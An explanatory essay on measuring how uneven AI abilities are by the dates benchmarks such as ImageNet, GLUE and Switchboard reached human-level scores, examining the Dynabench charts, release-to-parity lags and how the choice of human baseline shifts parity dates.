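# Measuring AI unevenness by the dates benchmarks reached human-level performance

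## Benchmarks, human baselines and uneven AI ability

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence largely by testing AI systems, and on many tests they also record how well people do. Since the early 2010s the best AI systems have caught up with people on one test after another, including well-known tests of classifying photographs, understanding written English and general knowledge. They caught up in different years, and on some tests they are still far behind. Some observers use the spread of those years to measure how uneven AI ability is, taking a wider spread to mean greater unevenness.

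Comparing the dates when AI reached human-level performance on different benchmarks is an appealing way to measure its unevenness because it needs only a list of tests and their dates. Whether the method works depends on how each date is determined.

### Tests and the people who sit them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. One recent benchmark, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), tests what people pick up from a scene without working it out. It has 522 questions about 288 images and 234 video clips. In one question, the model sees a striped flag on a pole and must say which way the wind is blowing. Models answer in their own words, and a grader checks each answer against a list of points that people wrote beforehand. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every point, according to *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)*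 (2026), the announcement by Elorian, which built the test with Scale AI. The score is the percentage of questions a model gets right in a single attempt.

A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same benchmark that AI systems take. Researchers recruit participants, give them the tasks, mark their answers and usually average the scores. The human baseline on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* was 93.1%.

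Every step of that procedure involves a choice. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how the human test differed from the AI test. These details vary enough in practice to be worth reporting. According to Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026), Alek Safar, who launched the clock-reading test ClockBench in September 2025, used five people as the baseline for 180 analogue clock faces. They read 89.1% of the clocks correctly. For LongBench v2, a test of questions about very long documents, the participants were experts with a 15-minute time limit. They scored 53.7%, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field from Stanford's institute for human-centred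 AI (HAI).

So "human level" can mean 93% on one test and 54% on another. Each figure is the score of a particular group on a particular occasion, not the level of humanity at large.

### Crossing the human line

The frontier is the best score any model has reached by a given date, so it can rise or stay flat but never fall. The human baseline normally stays where the researchers first set it. AI reaches human parity on a benchmark when the frontier first equals or exceeds the human baseline, and that day is the benchmark's parity date.

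Google's Gemini models passed the average human score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, between March and November 2025. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses a human average of 64.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March, scored 41%, and Gemini 3 Pro, released in November, scored 75%. The frontier includes every developer's models, however, so the benchmark's parity date would be earlier if a rival model passed 64.2% sooner.

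As of September 2026, ClockBench had no parity date because no model had reached its human baseline. When the benchmark appeared, the best model read 13.3% of the clocks correctly. A year later, Illingworth reports, the best score was 66.7%, still more than 20 points below the baseline set by five people.

### Parity and saturation

Parity with humans is different from saturation, the state in which a benchmark no longer separates the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation statistically. They take the five best scores on a benchmark and compare the gap between the first and the fifth with the gap that chance alone could produce, given the number of questions. If the actual gap is relatively small, the benchmark can no longer rank the top models. On an index built from this comparison, which does not use human scores, 29 of the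 60 text benchmarks they examined showed high or very high saturation.

Models reached human-level performance on LongBench v2 without saturating it. The best model in Stanford HAI's account scored 57.7%, four points above the experts, which left more than 40 points of the scale to distinguish better models from worse ones.

SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair real faults in open-source software, was roughly the reverse case. Early in 2026 Stanford HAI still placed the best models a little under the human baseline, but the top scores had bunched together: Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 77.2% and GPT-5.1, released six weeks later, about 76.3%. With only 500 tasks, two equally good models can easily score five points apart by chance, so a one-point gap doesn't show which is better. Faulty grading was also part of the problem. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that many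 of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions.

(Strictly, Akhtar and colleagues speak of saturation only when the leaders are also close to the highest score the benchmark allows, and of stagnation when they merely bunch. But they estimate that ceiling from the best score so far, and they concede that the two are often hard to tell apart.)

Grading errors in a programming benchmark can keep the best AI systems below the human baseline for months, and the late parity date would then look like a weakness in programming. Parity dates also do not show whether AI later stopped just above human level or went far beyond it.

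### What "uneven" means

Jaggedness is the usual word for the unevenness of an AI system's abilities. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) popularised the image with a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants on some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar.

Unevenness has to be measured against a reference point, because nobody is equally good at everything. Most people recognise a friend's face instantly but cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, and no one finds this strange. Morris and colleagues therefore compare a model's abilities with the human profile. A model with the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as people counts as smooth, even if it is better or worse than people across the board. The more its pattern differs from ours, the more jagged it is. Morris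 and colleagues also propose an index that measures jaggedness at a single moment.

Raw scores are therefore a poor guide to how close a model is to human performance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, the best result of any model in the October 2026 evaluation. The same score would nearly match the human experts on LongBench v2, but on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* it is almost 40 points below ordinary human performance. On the question about the flag, GPT-6 Astra and two leading rivals answered on all three attempts that the wind blew from right to left across the picture, when it was actually blowing toward the camera.

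The same model is very strong elsewhere. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects the model to the games. With a different harness the score was 99%, and ARC Prize said the model outperformed humans on 96% of the levels, in a statement reproduced in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). The size of the harness effect is a reason not to rely on any one of these percentages, but the contrast between outplaying people at unfamiliar puzzles and misreading a flag is large enough to hold despite it.

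### From crossing dates to unevenness

The spread in the dates when AI reaches parity with people in different domains measures how uneven its abilities are relative to people's. If AI had the same profile of strengths and weaknesses as people, but at a lower level, then as it improved it would match them in reading, mathematics, driving and every other domain at about the same time. If its profile is different, it matches people early where it is relatively strong and late where it is relatively weak, so the parity dates spread out. Charts that plot benchmark scores against a human line make this easy to see, and the best known is the 2021 Dynabench chart.

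Dates are useful for measuring unevenness because years are a common unit across benchmarks. Percentage scores don't share a unit, so ten points on a clock-reading test is not equivalent to ten points on a software test.

If the human baselines are sound, the dates also show how long AI matches or exceeds people at some tasks while remaining worse at others. This period begins when AI reaches human level at the first task and ends when it does so at the last. For example, if AI matched people at reading in 2020 and at household repairs in 2040, then for those twenty years the best AI would be at least as good as people at reading and worse than people at repairs. Using the dates to measure how uneven AI is during that period requires an additional assumption.

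AI has reached human baselines at different times on different benchmarks. Stanford HAI reports that by early 2026 the best models had met or passed the human baseline on older benchmarks of image classification, English and general knowledge, and had reached or come close to it on newer ones for PhD-level science and competition mathematics. They were still below it on software engineering and on operating a computer through its screen, though the best score on computer use was within about six points of the human score.

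### Why the scatter matters

The measure bears on a dispute about whether jaggedness, the unevenness of AI ability, will go away. In the talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's policy centre CSET, describes several views on which it will. One is that AI will soon be able to do everything a remote worker can, so its present gaps are a minor detail of the transition. Another is that AI will take over AI research and then fix its remaining weaknesses. People who hold views like these can cite a narrowing spread in the dates when benchmarks reached human-level performance as a sign that unevenness is temporary.

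Toner thinks the unevenness could well last even as AI keeps improving. Tasks are easier to train on when a computer can check the answers, which it can't do for tasks such as business strategy. AI may also lag on work that depends on context missing from the model's input, such as knowing which colleague to ask, on work where opponents try to make the system fail, and on physical work. Toner also urges more attention to the time gaps between the arrival of different capabilities, which are very close to what a scatter of parity dates records. If the scatter persists, it would support Toner's view.

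A theoretical argument in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It compares what a model knows to the pylons of a bridge, and its guesses to the spans between them. Doubling the number of pylons cuts spans of two and eight metres to one and four. Every span is safer, but the long one is still four times as long as the short one. Likewise, Gans argues, more scale makes a model more reliable everywhere but leaves its relative unevenness unchanged. The result rests on an assumed landscape of tasks and includes no profile of human ability, so it shows only that unevenness could survive improvement, not that it will. Morris and colleagues also expect jaggedness to last, though they allow that it may be temporary.

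In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and sees its remaining gaps in things like taste and judgment rather than simple errors. These gaps are harder to turn into a benchmark, so a list of the dates when AI reached human-level performance on benchmarks may miss them altogether.

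Morris and colleagues suggest that AI systems with highly uneven abilities are more likely to complement human workers, who keep an advantage wherever the AI is weak. Systems with more even abilities might have little effect on jobs until they become cheaper than people, and then replace them quickly across all kinds of work. The dates when AI matched human performance on different benchmarks look like an easy way to find out which outcome to expect.

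Measuring unevenness by parity dates has three problems. The human baseline depends on who took the test, so choosing different people changes the parity date even if the AI stays the same. Researchers decide when to publish a benchmark and what to include, often with current models' failures in mind, and these choices affect which crossings of the human baseline anyone can observe. The number of years between parity dates also depends on how fast AI improves, so if progress is twice as fast, the same difference in ability takes half as long to cross.

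## The Dynabench charts and the two spreads they contain

The best-known chart of AI catching up with people on benchmarks comes from *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), a paper about testing language software. The chart plots the best AI scores on several popular benchmarks over time, with a curve for each. Every curve starts at minus one, which represents AI's performance when the benchmark was new, and zero represents human performance.

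The figure held six benchmarks, judging by later charts that reuse its data. MNIST tests whether AI can recognize handwritten digits, Switchboard whether it can transcribe conversations, and ImageNet whether it can sort photographs into categories. Two versions of SQuAD test reading comprehension, and GLUE is a set of English-language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. AI took about 18 years to reach the human score on MNIST and about one year on GLUE, so the newer curves are far steeper than the older ones.

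The chart is good evidence that AI now reaches the human score sooner after a benchmark appears than it used to. It is much weaker evidence that AI's abilities are becoming more even, because only the dates on which the curves reach zero, not their steepness, are relevant to unevenness.

### An argument for tests that change

Kiela and colleagues drew the figure to show that fixed benchmarks quickly become too easy for new models, not to measure unevenness. When GLUE appeared in 2018, its creators thought that current methods couldn't solve it, but models matched human performance within a year. By 2021 a model also led the leaderboard of SuperGLUE, its harder replacement. Kiela and colleagues call this "saturation", although the zero line in their figure marks human-level performance.

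They did not believe that these models understood language as well as people do. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), which announced the project, gives examples of how a high score can mislead. In one well-known dataset, the model has to decide whether a statement follows from a passage, but it can do well without using the passage. In tests with questions about pictures, the answer to "how many" is often two, so a model can gain marks by guessing that number.

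Their remedy was Dynabench, a website where people interact with a current model and write new test items to make it fail. Someone might write a glowing restaurant review that ends with the customer saying they can't go back, hoping the model will classify it as a complaint. Other people check that the item is fair. When newer models can handle most of the collected items, the organisers start another round against those models.

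Results from the early rounds supported their suspicion. Across the four starting tasks, the share of items that fooled the model and passed the human check ranged from 33% for judging whether a statement follows from a text to 44% for detecting hate speech. Kiela and colleagues warn that these rates may not be comparable across tasks, because the interfaces and target models differed. On the task of judging whether a statement follows from a text, models that scored above 90% on two standard datasets scored no higher than 50% on the later rounds of an adversarial version, where a random guess among three answers is right a third of the time.

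The reading test is the most useful case for studying parity dates. Dynabench's version had the same format as SQuAD 1.1 and also used passages from Wikipedia. By 2021, AI had beaten the human score on SQuAD 1.1 but was still far behind people on Dynabench's adversarial questions. A parity date therefore applies to a particular benchmark. Extending it to a whole domain takes further argument, and Kiela and colleagues had collected evidence against that extension.

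Changing the test every round would also eliminate parity dates, which need a fixed human baseline and a fixed set of tasks. Meta AI presents it as an advantage that the process can never saturate, since people keep adding items that the latest models get wrong.

### From benchmarks to domains

Later versions of the chart kept the curves but renamed them. In December 2022, Max Roser included one in Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence*. Its scale ran from −100 to zero, and its curves were named after abilities, from handwriting recognition to language understanding. A reprint, the World Economic Forum's *How has AI developed over the years and what's next?* (2022), counts five such domains and calls AI's language and image recognition "comparable to those of humans" in a heading. ZME Science's *AI can now outperform humans in 5 key cognitive ways* is about the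 same five domains.

All three add that AI can still do badly outside the tests. But a reader who sees a curve labelled "reading comprehension" cross the human line will probably draw a conclusion about reading in general. If the curve had been labelled "SQuAD 1.1", the reader would at least have been prompted to ask what that was.

Kiela and three co-authors updated the figure themselves in *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), a post on the blog of the company Contextual AI. They called the original "hopelessly outdated" and drew a new plot of language-model benchmarks, then laid the new curves over the old ones. Six benchmarks were new to the chart:

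- SuperGLUE
- HellaSwag, which asks how a described scene continues
- MMLU, a broad test of academic and general knowledge
- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems
- HumanEval, which asks for short computer programs
- BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of tasks on which earlier models had fallen short of people

Contextual AI's updated post describes the newer curves as slightly less steep than those of GLUE and SuperGLUE, because researchers had built much harder tests after models quickly beat those two, and had started to evaluate models with few or no worked examples. It describes HellaSwag as basically solved by 2023, while models remained well short of the human score on BIG-Bench Hard. Progress on the newer benchmarks was still much faster than on those from before the recent boom in AI.

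Henshall (2023) included the chart in *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, published in TIME magazine that August. Henshall attributes the overall pace of progress to growth in computing power and data and to better algorithms, but does not discuss differences between domains.

Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) relabels the benchmarks most fully, giving each of the twelve its own domain. SQuAD 1.1 became "reading comprehension" and SQuAD 2.0 "reading comprehension with unanswerable questions". GLUE became "language understanding" and SuperGLUE "nuanced language interpretation". The staff chose the names after reviewing what each benchmark mainly tests, but others have chosen different names. HellaSwag is "predictive reasoning" in the Our World in Data chart and "common sense completion" in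 Voronoi's *AI vs. Humans* (2024), a graphic based on Contextual AI's data.

Five of the twelve "domains" (the two SQuADs, GLUE, SuperGLUE and HellaSwag) test understanding of written English, while only one tests speech and none tests physical work. If AI reaches human parity on five similar tests at about the same time, the parity dates bunch together, and AI looks more even across domains than it would on a list that gave each kind of ability equal weight.

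The Our World in Data version is also old. Its data end in 2023, and the page, last updated in April 2024, still had no later results in December 2026. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published in May 2024, extended the chart to that year and added benchmarks including the science test GPQA and the mathematics test MATH. A benchmark's curve can jump without a new model. GPT-4 scored 42.5% on MATH at first, and researchers later got 84.3% from the same model with better methods.

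A version covering 1998–2024 appeared again in the 2025 edition of the international safety report, according to *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026). That paper also reproduces a 2022 count by Ott and colleagues, who found that only about half of language benchmarks had results from three or more points in time. A curve needs several results, so all of these charts include only benchmarks that researchers kept using.

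### The scaling formula

Contextual AI's post gives the formula that puts scores from different benchmarks on one axis:

scaled score = (X − Human) / |Start − Human|

X is the AI score being plotted, Human is the human baseline, and Start is the best AI result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The vertical bars keep the bottom of the fraction positive. The formula gives −1 when X equals Start, 0 when X equals Human, and a positive number when a model beats the human baseline.

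OSWorld, a test of operating a computer through its screen, isn't on the Dynabench charts, but it is a convenient example. Stanford HAI reports that the best score rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six points of people, which puts the human baseline at about 72%. If 12% is the starting score, the initial gap was 60 points. The later score is 5.7 points below the baseline, and −5.7 divided by 60 is about −0.095, so AI had closed a little over 90% of the gap.

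The same result has a different value on each version of the chart. It would be −9.5 on the Our World in Data scale and about 90% on Voronoi's, which puts the starting score at 0% and the human score at 100%. Stanford HAI's own chart divides by the human baseline without adjusting for the starting score, which gives 92%. AI reaches the human score at the same time on all four scales, because each places that score on a fixed line.

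(The formula only works if higher scores are better. Researchers often report errors instead, as with the trained annotator in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, who got 5.1% of the images wrong. Anyone drawing the chart has to convert that to 94.9% correct first, or the curve will come out upside down.)

The starting score affects how steep a curve looks. Suppose OSWorld had tested a better system and reported a best score of 42%. The gap to people would have been 30 points instead of 60, so a ten-point improvement would raise the curve by 0.33 instead of 0.17. The score of 66.3% would sit at −0.19, twice as far below the human line, even though the AI is the same.

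The scaled score is zero only when X equals Human, whatever the value of Start. Weak baselines in a benchmark paper can therefore change the shape of a curve but not the date it reaches human parity.

Every completed curve rises from −1 to 0, so if the starting score dates from the benchmark's release, the average slope is one divided by the number of years AI took to reach parity. On Meta AI's figures, that is about 0.06 a year for MNIST, 0.17 for ImageNet and 1 for GLUE. The curves steepen from left to right because AI took less time to reach parity on the later benchmarks. The points where the curves meet the zero line, not the slopes, show when AI reached human level in different domains.

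### Two ways to measure the spread

Three quantities are enough to keep these things apart. Call a benchmark's release date R and its parity date T. The release-to-parity lag, L, is the time between them:

L = T − R

The date spread is how widely the parity dates vary across domains, and the lag spread is how widely the lags vary across benchmarks. Only the date spread is relevant to how uneven AI is. Either spread can be given as a range (the largest value minus the smallest) or as a standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from their average.

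The lags can differ widely when the parity dates are identical, and vice versa. If researchers released benchmarks in 2000, 2005, 2010 and 2015, and AI passed all four in 2020, the lags would be 20, 15, 10 and 5 years, and the chart would show steeper curves for newer benchmarks. But AI would have reached human level in all four domains at once, so the parity dates would have no spread. If AI instead passed each benchmark five years after its release, the lags and average slopes would be identical, but the parity dates would range from 2005 to 2020.

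The real cases in Meta AI's post are closer to the all-at-once pattern. The post gives the lag from release to human parity as about 18 years for MNIST, about six for ImageNet and about one for GLUE. MNIST dates from 1998, the year the charts begin, and AI Impacts gives 2009 for ImageNet. Adding each lag to the release year gives an approximate parity date.

| Benchmark | Release year (R) | Lag in years (L) | Implied parity year (T) |
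|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1998 | 18 | 2016 |
| ImageNet | 2009 | 6 | 2015 |
| GLUE | 2018 | 1 | 2019 |
| Range | 20 | 17 | 4 |

The lags span 17 years, while the parity dates span only four. AI reached human-level performance on ImageNet before MNIST, even though MNIST was released eleven years earlier.

The standard formula for the variance of a difference shows where the 17 years come from. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. Covariance, written Cov, is positive when benchmarks released later also tend to reach parity later. Because L is T minus R,

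Var(L) = Var(T) + Var(R) − 2Cov(T, R)

For the three benchmarks, the variance of the lags, in squared years, is 50.9 = 2.9 + 66.9 − 18.9. The parity dates contribute 2.9 and the release dates 66.9. The last term is subtracted because GLUE, the newest benchmark, was also the last on which AI reached parity. The standard deviation is 7.1 years for the lags and 1.7 years for the parity dates. Most of the narrowing in the chart therefore comes from the spread in release dates, because researchers published the three tests over twenty years and AI reached parity on all of them within a few years.

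Roser made much the same point in an endnote to the Our World in Data essay. The apparent speed-up depends partly on when researchers started comparing machines with people. If they had started testing language understanding much earlier, progress on it would look much slower.

It is easy to put numbers on this. Suppose someone had published GLUE in 1998, with the same tasks and the same human baseline, and AI had still passed it in 2019. Its lag would be 21 years instead of one. The three lags would be 18, 6 and 21 years, and the impression of ever faster progress would be gone. The parity dates would still be 2016, 2015 and 2019. (This assumes that an earlier GLUE would not have drawn researchers to the problem and brought the parity date forward, which it might have.)

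The lag is still the right measure for Kiela and colleagues' purpose, which was to find out how long a new benchmark stays useful. It is misleading to treat shorter lags as a sign that AI's strengths and weaknesses are evening out. How much release dates distort the picture more generally depends on which benchmarks researchers publish and when.

### Parity dates up to 2023

Three benchmarks is a small sample, and Meta AI probably picked them because they make a striking sequence. The 2023 chart has twelve. Voronoi's graphic gives the year AI matched people on several of them, and the citations in Kiela and colleagues' paper date most of the language benchmarks. The table combines these dates with the ones above. A dash means these sources give no year.

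| Benchmark | Domain label (Our World in Data) | Release year | Parity year | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwriting recognition | 1998 | 2016 (Meta AI) or 2018 (Voronoi) | 18 or 20 |
| Switchboard | Speech recognition | — | 2017 | More than 10 |
| ImageNet | Image recognition | 2009 | 2015 | 6 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Reading comprehension | 2016 | 2018 | 2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reading comprehension with unanswerable questions | 2018 | 2018 (uncertain) | Uncertain |
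| GLUE | Language understanding | 2018 | 2019 (Meta AI) or 2020 (Voronoi) | 1 or 2 |
| SuperGLUE | Nuanced language interpretation | 2019 | 2021 at the latest | 2 at most |
| HellaSwag | Predictive reasoning | — | 2023 | — |
| MMLU | General knowledge tests | — | — | — |
| GSM8K | Math problem-solving | — | Not reached | — |
| HumanEval | Code generation | — | Not reached | — |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Complex reasoning | — | Not reached | — |

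Voronoi gives a single year, 2018, for both versions of SQuAD. That seems right for SQuAD 1.1, since a Business Insider timeline lists an Alibaba system that scored 82.44 on Stanford's reading test in 2018, just above the human score. The date is less certain for SQuAD 2.0, which only came out that year, so the calculations below count SQuAD once. For SuperGLUE, Kiela and colleagues' paper shows only that a model had passed people by 2021. According to Contextual AI's post, models reached human level on it even faster than on GLUE, which would mean 2020 or earlier. The Switchboard figure comes from Roser's remark that speech recognition took more than a decade to approach human level.

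Four benchmarks have both a release year and a reasonably firm parity year: MNIST, ImageNet, SQuAD 1.1 and GLUE. With Meta AI's dates for MNIST and GLUE, the lags have a range of 17 years and the parity dates a range of four. With Voronoi's dates, the ranges are 18 and five years. The standard deviation is 6.8 or 7.4 years for the lags, depending on the source, and 1.6 or 1.8 years for the parity dates. Adding SuperGLUE would widen the range of parity dates to six years at most. As in the three-benchmark example, the lags are spread several times as widely as the parity dates.

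The size of the date spread is less robust. Calculating it doesn't require release years, so Switchboard and HellaSwag can be included. On Voronoi's dates, the six benchmarks reached parity in 2015, 2017, 2018, 2018, 2020 and 2023, a range of eight years with a standard deviation of 2.5 years. HellaSwag alone adds three years to the range. The four-year spread in Meta AI's example was partly the result of looking at only three benchmarks, so it isn't a sound measure of how uneven AI was.

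These dates also don't get closer together over time. The gaps between successive crossings are two years, one year, zero, two years and three years. Six benchmarks are far too few to establish a trend, but the crossings up to 2023 don't support the claim that AI is reaching human level in different domains at ever shorter intervals.

AI had not passed some of the benchmarks. Voronoi lists no parity year for GSM8K or HumanEval, and Contextual AI's post says models were still some way behind on only BIG-Bench Hard. Statisticians call such cases censored, because the parity date is known only to be later than the last observation. Leaving them out makes AI look more even than it was, because it removes the domains where AI was slowest to catch up.

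A simple way to include them is to give each the earliest parity date it could have had. The 2023 chart might have missed a crossing late that year, so the earliest possible date is 2023. With those three added, the standard deviation of the parity dates rises from 2.5 to about 2.9 years. This is a minimum. All three would be above the average already, so moving any of them to a later year can only increase the spread. The range is likewise eight years or more. (MMLU stays out of this calculation because Voronoi does not list it. Putting it in at 2023 makes almost no difference.)

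The data put no upper limit on the lag for benchmarks where AI had not yet reached human level. A test from 2021 that AI had not passed by 2023 had lasted two years and might go on to last ten. A chart of only completed curves will over-represent short lags among recent benchmarks, since a recent benchmark with a long lag cannot have a completed curve yet.

Finally, the dates are rough, and errors that hardly matter for the lag spread can change the date spread a lot. The sources disagree by two years about MNIST, which is half of the four-year date spread in Meta AI's example but only about an eighth of the lag spread.

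Some of the disagreement may come from how people read the chart. Our World in Data's *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024), the metadata file for its version of the chart, lists results for only four years before 2009 (1998, 2002, 2003 and 2006) and records years without months. When a chart joins two results several years apart with a straight line, the line can cross zero in a year when nobody reported a score. The first result at or above the human baseline, which sets the parity date, may come much later. Different human baselines could also produce a disagreement of this size, because on a benchmark like MNIST, where both people and machines make very few mistakes, a score just below the baseline differs very little from one just above it.

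## Which humans set the human level

A benchmark's parity date depends on which people set the human level. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that collects published human scores, lists two human scores for the mathematics test MATH, 40% from a computer science PhD student and 90% from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-4's first result on MATH, 42.5%, was above the student's score, but the 84.3% that researchers later got from the same model was still below the medallist's.

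T(b, h) is the parity date of benchmark b measured against group h. Choosing a stronger group can delay T(b, h) but never bring it forward. The delay is the time AI takes to get from one group's score to the other's, and it has ranged from under a year to about half a century.

### Choices behind a human score

The biggest choice is usually between ordinary people and experts. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, crowd workers (people who do small online tasks for pay) scored 34.5%. The benchmark's creators estimated the expert score at 89.8% without testing a group of experts. A model that scores anywhere in the roughly 55 points between these figures is above one published human level and below the other.

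GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with four options each, has three human scores. Experts in the relevant field scored 81.2% in the original study, and PhD-level experts whom OpenAI later recruited scored 69.7%. Skilled non-experts, who had or were working towards PhDs in other fields, scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

The way the creators chose the questions explains this odd result. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), they kept only questions that both expert checkers had answered correctly and most non-experts had got wrong. On the full set of 448 questions, the experts scored 65% and the non-experts 34%, so the selection pushed the two groups much further apart. It may also be why OpenAI's recruits, who had no part in the selection, did worse than the original experts. (Applied strictly, the rule would have put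 the original experts at 100%, so there must have been exceptions.)

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the test came out. AI had already reached parity with the non-experts, so the release-to-parity lag by that standard is zero. GPT-4 was still 31 or 42 points below the experts, depending on which expert score is used.

Researchers also have to decide whether to report an individual's score or a group's. A majority vote can be much more accurate than the individual voters. If five people each get 80% of true-or-false questions right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. The human score on HellaSwag, 95.6%, comes from a vote of five crowd workers. A typical single worker would presumably have scored lower, and AI would have passed that worker sooner. HellaSwag was the last of the six benchmarks in the previous section to reach parity, so the voting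 may explain part of the spread in those dates.

Even two human averages for the same benchmark can differ. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, above the human average of 64.2% that Morris and colleagues use. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists an average of 77% for crowd workers, which would put the model just below human level. It also lists 98% for a panel.

Human scores also depend on time and tools. The workers behind the human score on SQuAD 1.1 were advised to spend about 24 seconds on each question, which probably hurt their reading. The non-experts who took the full GPQA set had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour per question on average, but still scored only 34%. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, several teams with about 40 members in all had four and a half hours and internet access. The human score of 35% counts every problem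 that any team solved, so it doesn't represent the level of one person.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* treats the mean as the default way to summarise human scores. Developers who use another statistic have to justify it briefly, unless they summarise the model's results the same way. This default is sensible, but most well-known baselines are older than the standard and follow no common rule.

### ImageNet in 2012, 2015 or 2020

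The usual parity year for ImageNet, 2015, is based on one person's error rate. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) asked two people to do the same task as the models, which was to pick five labels for a photograph from a list of 1,000. An answer counted as correct if any of the five was the official label. The first person practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 and got 5.1% wrong. GoogLeNet, the best model of 2014, got 6.8% of the same images wrong.

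The second annotator practised on only 100 images and got 12.0% wrong. Almost half of these mistakes came from overlooking the right category in the long list, which reflects a lack of practice more than poor eyesight. GoogLeNet made far fewer errors than this annotator, so using this person as the human benchmark would have dated human parity to 2014 at the latest.

Both people labelled 204 of the images, which allows a direct comparison. The better annotator made 11 mistakes on these and GoogLeNet made 10, so on this smaller sample the model was already ahead. Russakovsky and colleagues also calculated the error of an "optimistic" human who is right whenever either annotator is right, and got 2.4%. (No real pair could be sure of matching this, since they would have to know which of them was right each time.)

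AI Impacts added a beginner level by having five untrained people try the task. Their accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%, or 19% error. AlexNet, a neural network, beat that median in 2012 with 15.3% error. In 2015 a later network reached 4.5% error and beat the annotator who had practised on 500 images. Using the trained annotator instead of the untrained median as the human level therefore makes the parity date three years later.

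More training shifts the human level again. For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), by Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, five of the researchers trained as labellers. They wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and consulted a dog-show judge about the breeds. They also changed the scoring, allowing one guess per image but accepting any label that correctly described something in it. All five scored 3 to 9 points higher than the models of early 2015, when claims of superhuman accuracy first appeared. Shankar and colleagues judged only the latest models, from 2020, to be on a par with the best labeller.

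Even 2020 is a generous date for parity. The labellers scored 91.9%, 94.7%, 95.7%, 96.2% and 97.3%, and the strongest model in Shankar and colleagues' main comparison scored 95.5%. That is above the labellers' average (95.2%), below their median (95.7%) and well below their best score. With 1,000 test images, the differences from the average and the median are too small to be meaningful, but a strict rule for dating parity would still give different answers depending on which human score it used.

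The same five people also labelled photographs from ImageNetV2, a new test set that some of the same researchers had built in 2019 by closely following the original procedure. The five people's scores barely changed, but the best model's score fell to 89.6%, below all of theirs.

Errors in the official labels make the human level even less certain. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that about 0.3% of the images had wrong labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They estimated that about 12% had wrong labels and found that a third deserved more than one label. The two estimates use different images and standards, and allowing five guesses per image hides some of the problem. But where a label is wrong, a careful person's correct answer counts as an error, while a model trained on similarly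 labelled photographs may have learned to give the wrong label.

### Two human error rates for telephone speech

Switchboard is a set of recorded telephone conversations between strangers on a given topic. Researchers often test speech recognition on it together with CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

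For years people cited a human error rate of 4% for transcribing conversational speech. When Microsoft researchers looked for the origin of this figure, they found only a reference to a "personal communication", so they measured human performance themselves, as Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) describe in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*. One week they added the test recordings to the work a commercial transcription company was already doing for Microsoft, without telling the transcribers. One person typed each transcript and another corrected it. Their error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. Microsoft's system had error rates of 5.8% and 11.0%, and the company announced human parity in October 2016.

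Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM thought Microsoft's 5.9% estimate of human error on Switchboard looked high. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), they had three transcribers with good records each transcribe the recordings, listening several times, and a fourth check the results. The best of the three had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's new system had error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%, lower than those of Microsoft's system but higher than the best transcriber's. Saon and colleagues called parity on CallHome "a distant dream", although Microsoft had announced it five months earlier.

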